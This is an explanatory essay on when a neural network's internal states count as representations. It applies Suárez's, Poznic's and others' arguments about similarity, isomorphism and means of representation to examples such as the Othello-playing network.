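# What Makes an AI System's Internal Model a Representation?

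## What is being asked when an internal model is said to represent something?

A neural network is a computer program that turns one list of numbers into another through a long series of simple calculations. It learns the settings for those calculations from data instead of having a programmer write them. Neural networks now play board games, recognise objects in photographs and produce text. Researchers sometimes report that a network contains an internal model of whatever it deals with. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) lists several such reports. In one, a network trained only on sequences of Othello moves developed internal states that track the board. Others describe similar states in language models that play chess, and states in large language models that track space and time.

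*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea of an internal model to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry a small-scale model of external reality in their heads and try out alternatives on it before they act. In 1948 Edward Tolman showed that rats that had learned a maze could take shortcuts they had never walked. Researchers still disagree about whether language models have anything comparable, partly over facts and partly over words. Two people can accept every measurement on the Othello network and still disagree about whether its states represent a board. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) recall heated conversations in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. The underlying philosophical question is what relation a structure inside a network must have to something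 outside it in order to represent it.

### How a neural network works

A network consists of many units arranged in layers. Each unit holds one number, its activation. In a network that reads handwritten digits from images of 28 by 28 pixels, for example, the input layer holds 784 brightness values, and the output layer holds ten numbers, one for the network's confidence in each digit. The layers in between are called hidden layers.

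Every connection between two units has a weight, a positive or negative number that fixes how strongly one unit affects the other. A unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on its connection, adds up the results, adds a constant (the bias) and passes the sum through a simple function. One common function replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums alone. If the incoming activations are 0.5 and 1, the weights 2 and −0.6 and the bias 0.1, the sum is 1 − 0.6 + 0.1, so the unit's activation is 0.5. For a whole layer the same step reads

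$$a_l = \sigma(W_l\,a_{l-1} + b_l)$$

where $a_{l-1}$ is the list of activations in the previous layer, $W_l$ the table of weights, $b_l$ the biases and $\sigma$ the simple function.

The list $a_l$ is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in space. A layer of 512 units gives a point in 512 dimensions, so researchers can ask which inputs land near each other, or whether some property increases along a particular direction. Activations last only while the network is processing one input, whereas the weights stay the same once training is over. In *Representation in LLMs*, Mallory therefore distinguishes content stored in a network's weights from content carried by its activation vectors. The position on an Othello board changes with every move, so any representation of it would be in the activations. If the network holds the rules of the game at all, they are more likely to be in the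 weights.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Connectionism* describes how training usually sets the weights. They start as random numbers. The researchers give the network an example, compare its output with the output they want, and adjust every weight slightly to bring the two closer. Training typically takes hundreds of thousands of these rounds. A loss function measures the gap between the actual and desired outputs. The squared loss, for instance, is the square of the difference, so an output of 0.7 where 1 was correct gives a loss of 0.09. For a language model, the desired output is the next piece of an existing text.

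People choose a network's layout, data and loss function, but not what its hidden layers will keep track of. According to *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (Stein and Raidl, 2026), even designers with full access to the learning process might not understand how the network learns. An engineer who draws a bridge decides which line stands for which girder. Nobody made that decision for the Othello network, which is the main reason ideas about representation from the philosophy of science need some work before they apply to it.

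### Three things called "the model"

The word "model" causes confusion here because in machine learning it usually means the whole trained network. Stein and Raidl call the network a "prediction function" to distinguish it from the models that scientists use to represent systems.

A scientific model, such as a set of equations for the climate or a cardboard model of a palace, is something people build or adopt to reason about something else. A whole trained network can also be a scientific model if scientists use it to study the phenomenon behind its training data. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) shows that philosophers still dispute whether such a network is suited to this use.

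An internal model is a structure inside a trained system whose parts and relations track those of some target. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical robot vacuum cleaner. The world is a living room, a camera supplies the network's input, and the network's output drives the motors. The internal model is the simplified state of the robot on a floor plan of the room. The network contains that model only if some simple function maps its activations to the state on the floor plan. An internal model may be as small as a single number. Researchers trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews and found one unit that tracked whether the review was favourable. Li and colleagues count that unit's activation as a model of the writer's state of mind.

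"World model" has another meaning in research on agents that learn by trial and error. *World Models* (2026) defines it as an internal model that predicts how an environment changes over time and how those changes depend on an agent's actions. Given the current state and an action, it assigns probabilities to the next state, the next observation and the reward. Engineers often build such a model as a separate module, so they know where it is, whereas researchers had to search for one inside the Othello network.

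An internal model is defined in terms of tracking, which is a weaker notion than representing. A person's heart rate tracks how excited they are, but few would say it represents excitement the way a diagram represents a machine. So discovering an internal model does not settle whether it represents anything.

### Source, target and accuracy

Two terms from the philosophy of science help to state the question. The source is the thing that does the representing, and the target is the thing it represents. In a portrait, the canvas is the source and the sitter is the target. In *Scientific Representation*, Mauricio Suárez (2010) uses the example of a line drawing of the Forth Rail Bridge, where the drawing is the source and the bridge is the target.

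Suárez points out that it makes no sense to ask how accurate a drawing is until we know what it represents. If the lines in a drawing of the Forth Rail Bridge instead represented the pattern of forces on a telegraph line, their accuracy might be very different. Even with the bridge as the target, accuracy depends on what the user wants to know. The drawing is a good guide to how the steel cantilevers relate to each other. It is a poorer guide to the height of the railway above the water, which changes with the time of day, and a very bad one to the shape of the river basin. The colour of the lines gives little idea of the colour of the bridge. Despite these inaccuracies, the drawing still represents the bridge, just as a caricature still represents its subject.

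Misrepresenting something is therefore different from not representing it. In a neural network, this difference determines what counts as an error. Suppose that a pattern of activations in the Othello network occurs in 100 games, and that a certain square holds a black disc in 95 of them and a white disc in the other five. The 95 per cent figure is the same whether or not the pattern represents a black disc on that square. If it does, the network got the board wrong five times. If the pattern is only a by-product of the calculation that happens to go along with black discs, the five games show an imperfect correlation but no mistakes.

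### Two senses of "representation"

Machine-learning researchers use the word "representation" constantly, usually without asking what makes something a representation. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) is typical in calling the vector of all hidden-unit activations on a given input the network's internal representation of that input. *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (2025) describes the general usage, in which a representation is a transformed version of the input data that captures information relevant to later tasks.

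In *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, Eamon Duede (2023) argues that talk of this kind conflates two conceptions of representation. In the functional sense, a representation is an internal state that plays a role in producing the system's behaviour. In the relational sense, it is something that stands for a target. Duede concludes that deep networks do represent in the relational sense, though largely as wholes. For a hidden layer, the functional question is close to trivial, because the layer sits between input and output and its activations are bound to be intermediate results of some kind. It is much harder to say whether those results stand for anything outside the network.

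An account of internal models needs both senses. The functional sense alone does not determine what a state represents. Someone could know exactly how a state contributes to the next move and still not know whether it represents the board, the list of moves so far or nothing in particular. Under the relational sense alone, a structure could count as a representation because it corresponds to the board, even if the rest of the network never uses it. A researcher could use such a structure as a representation, but it would be odd to call it the network's own.

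The idea of a "role" also needs care. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), a group of philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, deliberately offer no single definition of representation. They use "internal state" as a neutral term and ask whether the state carries information, whether the information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system actually uses it. A state can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. A rat looking for food in a maze may have states that carry detailed information about the texture of the walls, which doesn't help it find the food. The signals that leave the retina carry useful information about which object is in view, but the brain has to process it much further before it is in a usable format. A state can also carry useful information in a usable format without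 affecting behaviour.

### Four tests for any account

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* (2016, substantially revised May 2026) gives five conditions that a good account of representation should meet. Four of them matter here. The other, that the account explain how mathematics applies to the physical world, has little bearing on what makes an internal model about one thing and not another.

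An account of representation must explain surrogate reasoning, which is reasoning about a source to reach conclusions about its target. A doctor, for example, studies an X-ray to learn about a patient's bones. The philosophers Craig Callender and Jonathan Cohen hold that a salt shaker can represent Madagascar if someone stipulates that it does. Even if they are right, the stipulation gives nobody a way to learn about Madagascar from the salt shaker. Callender and Cohen reply that usefulness is a separate, practical matter, but this leaves open where the usefulness comes from. With a network, it is also unclear whether the reasoning is done by the researcher who inspects the activations or by some later part of the network.

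An account of representation must also allow for misrepresentation. J. J. Thomson's early model of the atom was still a model of the atom, even though it was wrong. Baker and colleagues show why this requirement is hard to meet. Someone wearing prismatic glasses that flip the image entering the eyes might reach left for an object on the right. We would naturally say that their visual system misrepresents where the object is. Yet their visual states depend on the scene just as reliably as anyone else's and carry the same amount of information. An account based only on information therefore gives no grounds for calling one person's states mistaken and the other's correct.

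Representation also has a direction. A photograph can represent the cracks in an aeroplane's wing, but the wing does not represent the photograph. Correlation alone cannot explain this direction because it is symmetric. An account based only on correlation would make causes represent their effects as readily as effects represent their causes.

Finally, some models have no target. Scientists built models of the ether and of phlogiston, and neither exists. An account of representation has to cover such models, but this condition is looser than the others, because the account can treat them as representing in a different sense from models with real targets, or as not representing at all. The same problem arises for a language model that continues a story about an invented city. Its internal states may keep track of the streets, but there is no city for them to correspond to.

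None of the tests requires an internal model to be a copy of its target. A floor plan that leaves out the furniture can still represent the room. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry warns against the idea that a representation must mirror its target, and recalls stories by Lewis Carroll and Jorge Luis Borges in which mapmakers produce a map as large as the country that people then abandon.

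The conditions come from work on scientific models, which people build and interpret, so they may not be enough for networks. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière give their own list for artificial networks. They too think a theory should explain error, and they add that it should separate genuine content from mere correlation, identify which internal states carry the content, and help predict what happens when researchers intervene on those states. The last two requirements hardly arise for a drawing on paper, because anyone can see its lines.

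Coelho Mollo and Millière also point out that a system can have internal states with representational content without having a mind, understanding language or being conscious. The Stanford entry lists thermometer readings as scientific representations, and no one thinks a thermometer understands the weather. Someone who doubts that language models understand anything can therefore accept evidence that the models' internal states represent things without giving up that doubt.

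### The order of the questions

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Representation* divides accounts of representation into those that consider only the source and the target and those that add an agent who uses the source to stand for the target. It makes sense to begin with the first, simpler kind and ask why a match between model and target is not enough. Suárez's idea of a means of representation brings in a user, which raises the question of who uses a trained network. Scientists are easy candidates, but the AI system itself is a harder case. It leads to the questions of when a structural correspondence inside a network counts as representation, and whether a language model's states are about the world or only about text. The next questions concern evidence, including how researchers can distinguish a relation that the network uses from one that is merely present, and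 whether anyone can specify that relation when it came from training rather than from a modeller's choice. What makes an internal model a representation depends on all these answers, so that question comes last.

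## Why is a match between model and target not enough?

One natural view is that something represents a target if it matches it. A drawing of the Forth Rail Bridge would represent the bridge because it looks like the bridge, and a good map would represent the land because it arranges its towns the way the land does. Likewise, the Othello network's states would represent the board if they matched it. Researchers could then settle the question by comparing the states with the board, without considering anyone's intentions or how the network was trained.

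Philosophers discuss two versions of the idea. According to the similarity view, a source represents a target if and only if the two are similar, meaning they share some properties. According to the structural view, a source represents a target if and only if their structures are isomorphic, a term defined below.

"If and only if" combines the claim that a match is sufficient for representation (anything that matches a target represents it) with the claim that a match is necessary (nothing represents a target without matching it). The objections to sufficiency are much stronger than those to necessity.

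### Structures and mappings

A structure is a set of objects with one or more relations on them. A relation is only a list of the objects it holds between, and as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, it doesn't matter what the objects are or what the relation means. For example, the four seasons with the relation "comes just before" form a structure with four objects and four ordered pairs: (winter, spring), (spring, summer), (summer, autumn) and (autumn, winter).

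An isomorphism pairs the objects of two structures one to one, with none left over, so that a relation holds in one structure exactly when the corresponding relation holds in the other. If $f$ takes each object in the target $T$ to its partner in the source $S$, then for all objects $a$ and $b$ in the target

$$R_T(a,b) \iff R_S(f(a),f(b))$$

A homomorphism needs only half of this:

$$R_T(a,b) \Rightarrow R_S(f(a),f(b))$$

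A homomorphism can send several objects in the target to the same object in the source. Suppose the target is the cycle of four seasons, and the source alternates between two states. If winter and summer go to one state, and spring and autumn go to the other, then each change of season matches a change of state. This mapping is a homomorphism but not an isomorphism, because four seasons can't be paired one-to-one with two states.

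### Four states and two targets

Now suppose that a small network has four internal states and always moves through them in the same order, from $s_1$ to $s_2$, $s_3$, $s_4$ and back to $s_1$. There are 24 ways to pair the states with the seasons. Four of them preserve the order, because the partner of $s_1$ determines all the others:

| $s_1$ | $s_2$ | $s_3$ | $s_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| winter | spring | summer | autumn |
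| spring | summer | autumn | winter |
| summer | autumn | winter | spring |
| autumn | winter | spring | summer |

The states match the compass headings equally well. Someone who keeps making quarter turns to the right faces north, east, south, west and then north again, so there are four isomorphisms here too. The match therefore doesn't determine whether the states are about seasons or headings. Even if we know they are about seasons, the match doesn't determine which state stands for winter.

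A richer structure would have fewer matches, but it can still match more than one target. Suppose the states also differ in strength, with $s_3$ the strongest, $s_1$ the weakest and the other two equal. If "stronger than" has to correspond to "has longer days than", only one pairing with the seasons is left, and $s_1$ must be winter. But the walls of a house in northern Europe have the same structure. The south wall gets the most sun, the north wall the least, and the east and west walls about the same amount. The extra relation settles which state goes with which season, but not whether the states are about seasons or walls.

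Large structures can have the same ambiguity. Rotating an Othello board 180 degrees changes neither the starting position nor the rules. So if we consider only which squares are neighbours and which moves are legal, any states that match the board match it in at least two ways.

### Is a match sufficient?

In *Scientific Representation: Against Similarity and Isomorphism* (2003), Suárez gives five arguments against reducing representation to similarity or isomorphism. They concern variety, logical properties, misrepresentation, non-sufficiency and non-necessity. In *Representation and Similarity* (2015), Poznic examines them in detail and concludes that they refute the claim that either relation is sufficient for representation, but not the claim that either is necessary.

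According to the argument from logical properties, similarity and isomorphism, like correlation, run in both directions, so they can't explain why representation runs in only one. Everything is also similar to itself, yet most things don't represent themselves. Suárez adds that if A is isomorphic to B and B to C, then A is isomorphic to C, but representation need not carry over in this way. For example, Francis Bacon painted a variation on Velázquez's portrait of Pope Innocent X, and Suárez takes Bacon's picture to represent the portrait but not the Pope. That example is debatable, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

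One reply is that similarity may not run in both directions. Poznic mentions psychological studies in which people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China is to North Korea. Another reply is to use homomorphism, which can run in one direction only. The four seasons map onto the two alternating states, but not the reverse, because no two seasons each come just before the other. But every structure is homomorphic to itself, and when source and target have exactly the same structure, as the four states and the seasons do, homomorphisms run in both directions, so homomorphism doesn't give a direction in these cases.

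The non-sufficiency argument is that two things can match without either one representing the other. The Stanford entry gives an example from Hilary Putnam, in which an ant crawling on sand accidentally traces a line that looks like Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill and is not trying to draw him, so the line is not a picture of him, although a passer-by could use it as one. Similarly, mathematicians studied non-Euclidean geometries long before Einstein used them to describe spacetime. If isomorphism were enough for representation, their work would already have represented spacetime, and Riemann would have discovered general relativity.

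Not everyone shares these intuitions. *Informational versus functional theories of scientific representation* (Chakravartty, 2009) discusses the philosopher Steven French's example of wind and sea carving the equations of special relativity into a beach. French suggests that we would take the grooves to represent relativistic phenomena regardless of anyone's intentions. Chakravartty replies that if we do, it is because people already use marks of that shape to represent those phenomena. This seems right, since someone from a culture with a different notation would see only grooves.

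Part of the argument from misrepresentation also concerns sufficiency. Suppose a friend of yours happens to look like Velázquez's Pope, and a visitor takes the portrait to be of your friend. The visitor has made a mistake that Suárez calls mistargeting. On the similarity view there is no mistake, because the portrait does resemble your friend. Similarly, if the four states represent seasons and an observer takes them to represent headings, nothing in the structure shows that the observer is wrong.

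These arguments are convincing, but few philosophers hold the view they refute. Chakravartty points out that most defenders of similarity or isomorphism never claimed it was sufficient for representation, and Poznic finds no one who defends the two "if and only if" statements in their simple form. The arguments are more useful when applied to neural networks. A researcher who concludes that a network's states represent a board only because they match it is treating a match as sufficient.

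### Is a match necessary?

The other part of the argument from misrepresentation is that a model can represent its target inaccurately. If a single relation in the model is wrong, the model is not isomorphic to its target, so the structural view implies that it doesn't represent the target at all. The similarity view allows some errors, since two things can share some properties and differ in others. Suárez objects that errors in science are more often quantitative. Newtonian mechanics, for example, gives slightly wrong values for the motions of the planets, and the similarity view sets no limit on how far off the values can be.

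Poznic replies that similarity comes in degrees. Scientists often predict a value with a margin of error, $X \pm \Delta$, and the model is similar enough if the measured value falls within that margin. The size of the margin depends on what the model is used for. Poznic accepts that this brings in a value judgement. Anyone who wants to define representation without mentioning people's purposes therefore can't use this reply.

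The reply works well for near misses such as Newtonian mechanics but is less convincing for bad models. If representation requires a certain degree of similarity, a model that falls below it fails to represent its target at all. Early in training, for example, an Othello network's internal board might be wrong about most squares. We might want to say that the network has a poor model of the board that improves with training. But if similarity is required, it has no model of the board until the errors become small enough.

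Defenders of the structural view have responded by requiring a weaker mapping. Bartels (2006), in *Defending the Structural Concept of Representation*, uses homomorphism. Pero and Suárez, in *Varieties of Misrepresentation and Homomorphism*, test this proposal against the billiard-ball model of a gas, which treats gas molecules as small elastic balls. The model leaves out some properties that gases have, such as thermal conductivity, and they call this omission abstraction. It also includes properties that gas molecules lack, such as the hardness of billiard balls, and they call this addition pretence.

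Homomorphism allows pretence but not abstraction, as the four states show. Suppose the network can also jump from $s_2$ to $s_4$, although autumn never directly follows spring. This is a pretence, but the mapping from seasons to states is still a homomorphism because every relation among the seasons has a counterpart among the states. If the network instead stops at $s_4$ and never returns to $s_1$, this is an abstraction. The step from autumn to winter has no counterpart, so the mapping is no longer a homomorphism. Ruling out abstraction is awkward because nearly every scientific model leaves something out. Pero and Suárez add that Bartels's own definition is stricter than the standard one and excludes pretence as well, because it also requires every relation in the source to have a counterpart in the target.

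A defender could avoid the problem by describing the gas without its thermal conductivity. The model would then omit nothing in the target's structure. But the structure doesn't determine which properties to leave out of the description, so someone has to choose them.

Homomorphism can also be too weak. If a source has a state that always follows itself, mapping every season to that state satisfies the definition, because each season's successor maps to the state's successor. A network stuck in one state forever would therefore count as matching the cycle of the seasons, and any other cycle.

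Otávio Bueno and Steven French propose a different weakening, partial isomorphism. In their structures, a relation can hold for a pair of objects, not hold, or be left open, and only the settled pairs need to match. This suits models that are incomplete because scientists don't yet know everything about the target. According to the Stanford entry, partial isomorphism helps with omissions, but it is unclear how it handles distortions, where the model gives a definite wrong answer. French argues in *Identity Conditions, Idealisations and Isomorphisms* (2021) that the approach can accommodate idealisation.

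Suárez's non-necessity argument poses a dilemma for the view that representation requires similarity. Any two things share some property, such as existing after the Big Bang. If every property counts, similarity is necessary for representation only trivially, because things that don't represent each other are similar too. If only relevant properties count, defenders of the view have to explain which ones are relevant, and answering that they are the respects in which the source represents the target would be circular. Suárez also gives two counterexamples. Picasso's *Guernica* has no obvious relevant similarity to the things it represents, and the marks that make up an equation look nothing like the quantum particle it represents.

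Poznic answers that the research question determines what is relevant before any modelling starts, so no general definition of relevance is needed. An engineer who wants to know whether a bridge will bear a load already knows that its colour is irrelevant. Poznic sets *Guernica* aside because it is not a scientific representation. Poznic and Chakravartty both reply that the thing to compare with the target is the mathematical structure an equation specifies, not the ink it is written in. That structure can be similar to the behaviour of a particle.

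The answer about equations is a good one, but it is harder to apply to networks. A list of activations looks no more like an Othello board than an equation looks like a particle, but physicists learn conventions for working out which structure an equation specifies. There is no such convention for the activations of a trained network, so researchers have to find a way of reading them, and different ways can give different structures. Poznic's answer about relevance has a similar limit, because a researcher's question can determine which similarities matter to the researcher, but not which ones matter to how the network works.

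The argument from variety is the weakest of the five. Suárez points out that scientists use different relations in different cases. An engineer relies on similarity when using a scale model of a bridge, and on isomorphism when using a diagram of it. Neither relation covers all cases, which also include the billiard-ball model and the equations of quantum mechanics. Poznic replies that isomorphism is a kind of similarity, as Suárez accepts, so the similarity view can cover both the scale model and the diagram. The argument also has a gap if someone uses it to deny that a particular relation is necessary for representation. As Suárez explains in *An Inferential Conception of Scientific Representation*, it concerns the means of representation (the relations people actually use), while the other four concern what makes something a representation. So people might use many different relations even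 if all representations had one relation in common.

The argument that similarity isn't necessary for representation is therefore incomplete. Chakravartty notes that Suárez accepts that a source must be related to its target in a way that lets us infer features of one from the other. Chakravartty thinks any such relation will be a form of similarity. That may be true, but only if "similarity" is broad enough to cover how a map, an equation and a wiring diagram each relate to their targets. If it is that broad, we can no longer use it to decide what to look for inside a network.

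### What structure does the target have?

Isomorphism is a relation between structures, and a bridge is a physical object, so we have to specify the bridge's structure before we can say that a drawing is isomorphic to it. Suárez (2010) shows that there is more than one way to do this. We could treat the beams as the objects and relate the ones that cross, or treat the crossing points as the objects and classify them by how many beams meet there. There are more crossing points than beams, so the two structures are not isomorphic. The bridge has both, and a drawing that is isomorphic to one is not isomorphic to the other.

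Even in a board game like Othello, where the rules list the squares and pieces, the board can be described in more than one way. A disc can be labeled as black or white, or as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Under the second description, a disc's label changes every time the turn passes, even if nobody touches the disc.

One proposal is that the model matches a data model, a cleaned-up set of measurements of the target. Data models are mathematical, so they can be isomorphic to a theory. But engineers modeling a bridge want to represent the bridge itself, not their measurements of it. Bas van Fraassen replies that there is no practical difference between the two for someone using the model. Poznic suggests that the bridge exemplifies the structure the data describe. Both replies allow structural comparison, but they rely on a further relation between the data and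 the bridge, which isomorphism doesn't explain.

The mathematician Max Newman (1928) raised a more serious problem in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"*. He argued that any collection with enough members can be given any structure, so knowing only the structure tells us almost nothing. Newman was objecting to Bertrand Russell's view that we can infer the structure of the external world from the structure of our explanations, even if we cannot know that things in the world share the qualities of our experiences (Champagne 2012, *Russell and the Newman Problem Revisited*).

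The objection follows from the definition of a relation as a list of pairs. Take a drawer that contains a spoon, a key, a stamp and a button. Pair $s_1$ with the spoon, $s_2$ with the key, $s_3$ with the stamp and $s_4$ with the button. If $g$ is this pairing, define a relation on the contents of the drawer by copying the relation among the states:

$$R_T=\{(g(a),g(b)) : R_S(a,b)\}$$

The new relation consists of the pairs (spoon, key), (key, stamp), (stamp, button) and (button, spoon). It is a valid mathematical relation, and it makes the drawer isomorphic to the network's four states. The same procedure works for any four objects. So if we know just that *some* relation on the target matches the states, we can conclude only that the target has at least four members.

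The natural response is to allow only relations that are really there, such as one season following another in time, and to exclude those made up by listing pairs. A claim of isomorphism is then informative again, because "the order of the states matches the order of the seasons" could easily be false. But it is no longer a claim about structure alone, because it depends on which relations in the target count. In *Is Structure Not Enough?*, Votsis defends Russell more directly, arguing that Newman does not show structural claims to be uninformative.

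Li and colleagues require the function from activations to target to be simple. This makes it much harder to invent a match, because an arbitrary pairing between thousands of activation patterns and thousands of board positions would usually be very complicated. But the researcher still chooses the target.

### Adding someone who proposes the match

Including a user in the account solves many of these problems. The philosopher Ronald Giere holds that scientists use a model to represent part of the world for some purpose, by proposing that the two are similar in certain respects and to certain degrees. In a structural version, they propose an isomorphism instead. The user chooses the target, which gives representation a direction and excludes the drawer. The proposal can also be false, so a wrong model is still a model of its target. Models of the ether remain difficult because there is no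 ether for them to be similar to.

The drawback of Giere's account is that similarity no longer makes a model a representation. The Stanford entry points out that the model represents its target because a user proposes that the two are similar, even if they aren't. Similarity becomes a standard for judging the model. Toon (2012) is sympathetic to bringing in scientists' activities but argues that Giere's account doesn't capture what they do when they use a model to represent the world.

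Bartels tries to keep a larger role for structure. On this account, a source can *potentially* represent anything that stands in the right homomorphism to it, and a separate mechanism picks out the actual target. The mechanism may be someone's intention or a causal connection, like the one between a photograph and its subject. If the mechanism picks out a target that doesn't stand in the right homomorphism to the source, the source misrepresents that target.

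Pero and Suárez object that the mechanism alone determines what the source is about. Since it can pick a target that doesn't match, a match isn't necessary for the source to be about that target. Structure also can't determine the target when several candidates match. The four states match both the seasons and the headings, so if the mechanism picks the seasons, an observer who picks the headings is wrong only because of the mechanism.

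Bartels's causal option is still attractive for neural networks, since nobody proposed a target for the Othello network's states during training. Chakravartty doubts that causes are enough even for photographs, which he thinks depend on what people intend to do with cameras. But he leaves open the possibility that an animal's sensory states are about its surroundings because of how those surroundings affect it. The same could be true of a trained network's states.

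### What a match explains

A match does explain why some representations are useful, even though it can't do everything the two views require of it. An engineer can measure a drawing of a bridge and correctly conclude that one span is twice as long as another because the drawing preserves the ratio. Poznic thinks it would be a miracle if models regularly led to true conclusions without being similar to their targets. In *The structural view of representation*, Ghins also treats a transfer of structure as necessary for a representation to succeed, though the account includes a user and a context as well.

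Suppose someone uses the four states to keep track of the seasons, with $s_1$ standing for winter and $s_3$ for summer. They see that $s_3$ comes two steps after $s_1$ and conclude that summer comes two seasons after winter. They are right because the states and the seasons have the same order. If the network had gone from $s_1$ to $s_3$ to $s_2$, the same method would have put summer straight after winter. The states would still have represented the seasons for that person, though inaccurately.

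Even a perfect match doesn't guarantee accuracy. If the network is in $s_1$ every spring, this person will always get the order of the seasons right and the current season wrong.

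## What does Suárez mean by a means of representation?

Suárez calls a relation a means of representation when someone relies on it to work out something about the target. The person with the four-state network relied on the order of the states to work out that summer comes two seasons after winter. To work out which season has the longest days, they could have relied on the strengths of the states instead. Suárez distinguishes the means from the constituents of representation, which would be whatever relation makes a source represent a target.

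### Two definitions

Suárez introduced the distinction in his 2003 paper against similarity and isomorphism. Under the definition Poznic quotes from it, a relation is the means of representation at a given time if and only if it is "actively considered" at that time by someone studying the target by reasoning about the source.

According to Suárez (2010), a relation is a means of representation at a given time and in a given context if some user employs it then and there to draw inferences about the target from the source.

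The change from considering to employing matters because people can do either without the other. An engineer might consider whether the colours in a drawing match the bridge but conclude nothing from them. An experienced map reader might employ the scale to judge a distance correctly without considering it. The newer wording is also easier to apply to machines, since it is hard to say what it would mean for a program to consider a relation. Whether a machine can be a user at all is a separate question.

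The 2010 definition also replaces "if and only if" with "if", so it gives only a sufficient condition. Taken strictly, it leaves open whether a relation that nobody employs could be a means. Suárez probably does not intend this, since *Deflationary Representation, Inference, and Practice* (2015) describes the means as whatever relations or properties users in fact employ to draw their conclusions. It is therefore reasonable to treat actual use as a requirement.

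In 2003 Suárez held that a source and target can have only one means of representation at a time, but by 2010 he had dropped this restriction. This was sensible, because two engineers can rely on different features of the same drawing at the same moment.

### One relation for all cases, or a relation for each case

Suárez (2010) points out that the definitions of constituents and means put their quantifiers ("there is" and "for every") in opposite orders. The difference is like that between "there is a key that opens every door" and "for every door, there is a key that opens it". Only the first requires a master key, because the second could be true even if every lock were different.

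The constituents of representation would be a master key:

$$\exists R\;\,\forall S\,\forall T:\quad S \text{ represents } T \iff R(S,T,x)$$

Here $S$ is the source, $T$ is the target, and $x$ stands for anything else the relation involves, such as a user or a purpose. The same $R$ has to work for portraits, equations and scale models. For means, the order is reversed:

$$\forall o\;\,\exists R':\quad \text{the user in } o \text{ employs } R' \text{ to draw inferences about } T \text{ from } S$$

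where $o$ is any occasion on which someone reasons about a target from a source. $R'$ can change with the user, the time and the context. Someone who identifies the relation that a user employs in one case, or in a hundred, has therefore not shown that all representations have a relation in common.

### One drawing, several means

The drawing of the Forth Rail Bridge shows how much the means can vary even when the source and target stay the same. Most of these examples come from Suárez (2010):

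| What the user wants to know | What the user relies on | How well it works |
|---|---|---|
| How the cantilevers connect | Which lines meet | Well |
| The height of a tower | The ratio between two lengths | Well |
| The height of the track above the water | The gap between two lines | Less well |
| The colour of the steel | The colour of the lines | Badly |
| The strength of the bridge | The texture of the paper | Very badly |

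Suppose a tower is 4 centimetres high in the drawing and a span is 20 centimetres long. A user who knows that the real span is 500 metres can use this 1 to 5 ratio to conclude that the real tower is 100 metres high. Someone who judges the strength of the steel from the texture of the paper is also using a means, but a useless one. The drawing represents the bridge in all five cases, and at most one of the five relations could be what makes it represent the bridge. The others must be means without being constituents.

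The means a user can employ also depend on what the user knows. Suárez describes how the engineer Benjamin Baker designed the bridge after the nearby Tay Bridge collapsed in 1879, when resistance to side winds had become the overriding concern. Baker used tubes for the arms in compression, because tubes resist squeezing well, and open lattices for the arms in tension, because lattices catch less wind. Only a reader who knows this can tell from the shapes in the drawing which parts of the bridge the load squeezes and which parts it stretches.

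### Hughes and Galileo's diagram

Suárez developed his account of representation partly from an earlier one by the philosopher R. I. G. Hughes (1997). Hughes describes modelling in three steps. The modeller lets the source stand for the target (denotation), works out a result within the source (demonstration), and applies the result to the target (interpretation).

Hughes's example is a diagram by Galileo, which Suárez also discusses. Galileo wanted to compare a body moving at a constant speed with one that starts from rest and speeds up evenly. In the denotation step, a line stands for a period of time $t$, and lines at right angles to it stand for the speed at each moment. The constant speed $v$ then gives a rectangle, and the increasing speed gives a triangle. The demonstration is pure geometry. If the triangle is twice as high as the rectangle, the two have the same area:

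$$\tfrac{1}{2}\cdot t\cdot 2v = t\cdot v$$

In the interpretation step, Galileo takes area to stand for distance travelled. He concludes that the two bodies cover the same distance in the same time if the accelerating one reaches twice the speed of the other. For example, a body moving at 10 metres per second for 6 seconds covers 60 metres, and so does one that accelerates evenly from 0 to 20 metres per second in those 6 seconds.

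A triangle has no noticeable resemblance to a falling body until Galileo lets area stand for distance. This supports Suárez's view that people don't need to start from a similarity to reason with a model.

Suárez (2010) objects that Hughes's account seems to imply that a drawing clearly labelled with the name of the bridge it shows is not yet a representation if nobody has worked anything out from it. He also objects that the account requires denotation, and nobody can denote what doesn't exist, so models of the ether would not represent anything. The account has a similar problem with the drawings of the Forth Rail Bridge, because Baker's team made them before the bridge existed.

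### Force and capacity

In 2004, Suárez proposed a replacement, the inferential conception of scientific representation. Under this conception, a source represents a target only if the source's representational force points towards the target and the source allows competent, informed people to draw specific inferences about the target.

Representational force is a source's capacity to lead a competent and informed user to its target. It depends on how people intend to use the source. A spiral staircase, for example, can represent the mechanics of a spring for one group and the structure of DNA for another. Suárez (2010) adds that force belongs to a shared practice, not to anyone's private thoughts. Someone could even adopt a drawing that arose by chance, and the practice that grew up around it would determine its proper target.

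Scientific representation requires more than force. Suárez also requires the source to support specific inferences, meaning conclusions about the target that an arbitrary sign for it would not support. If people used the drawing of the bridge as an emblem of Edinburgh, its force would point to the city, but they could learn no more about Edinburgh from it than from any other emblem.

Suárez illustrates the difference with two pens and a sheet of paper. Suppose you stipulate that the paper stands for the sea and the pens for two ships. By moving the pens across the paper, you can see that the ships' paths may cross and the ships may collide. Now suppose you stipulate instead that the pens stand for the sea and the paper for the ships. This is just as good a stipulation, but moving the pens and paper no longer shows that two ships could collide. The objects and the target are the same in both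 cases, but the first stipulation lets someone infer more about the target.

The inferences have to be correct, but their conclusions can be false. Suárez imagines a photograph of himself waving a British flag at a royal parade. An informed viewer might reasonably infer that he is British, which is false. The photograph still represents him, so the account allows for misrepresentation.

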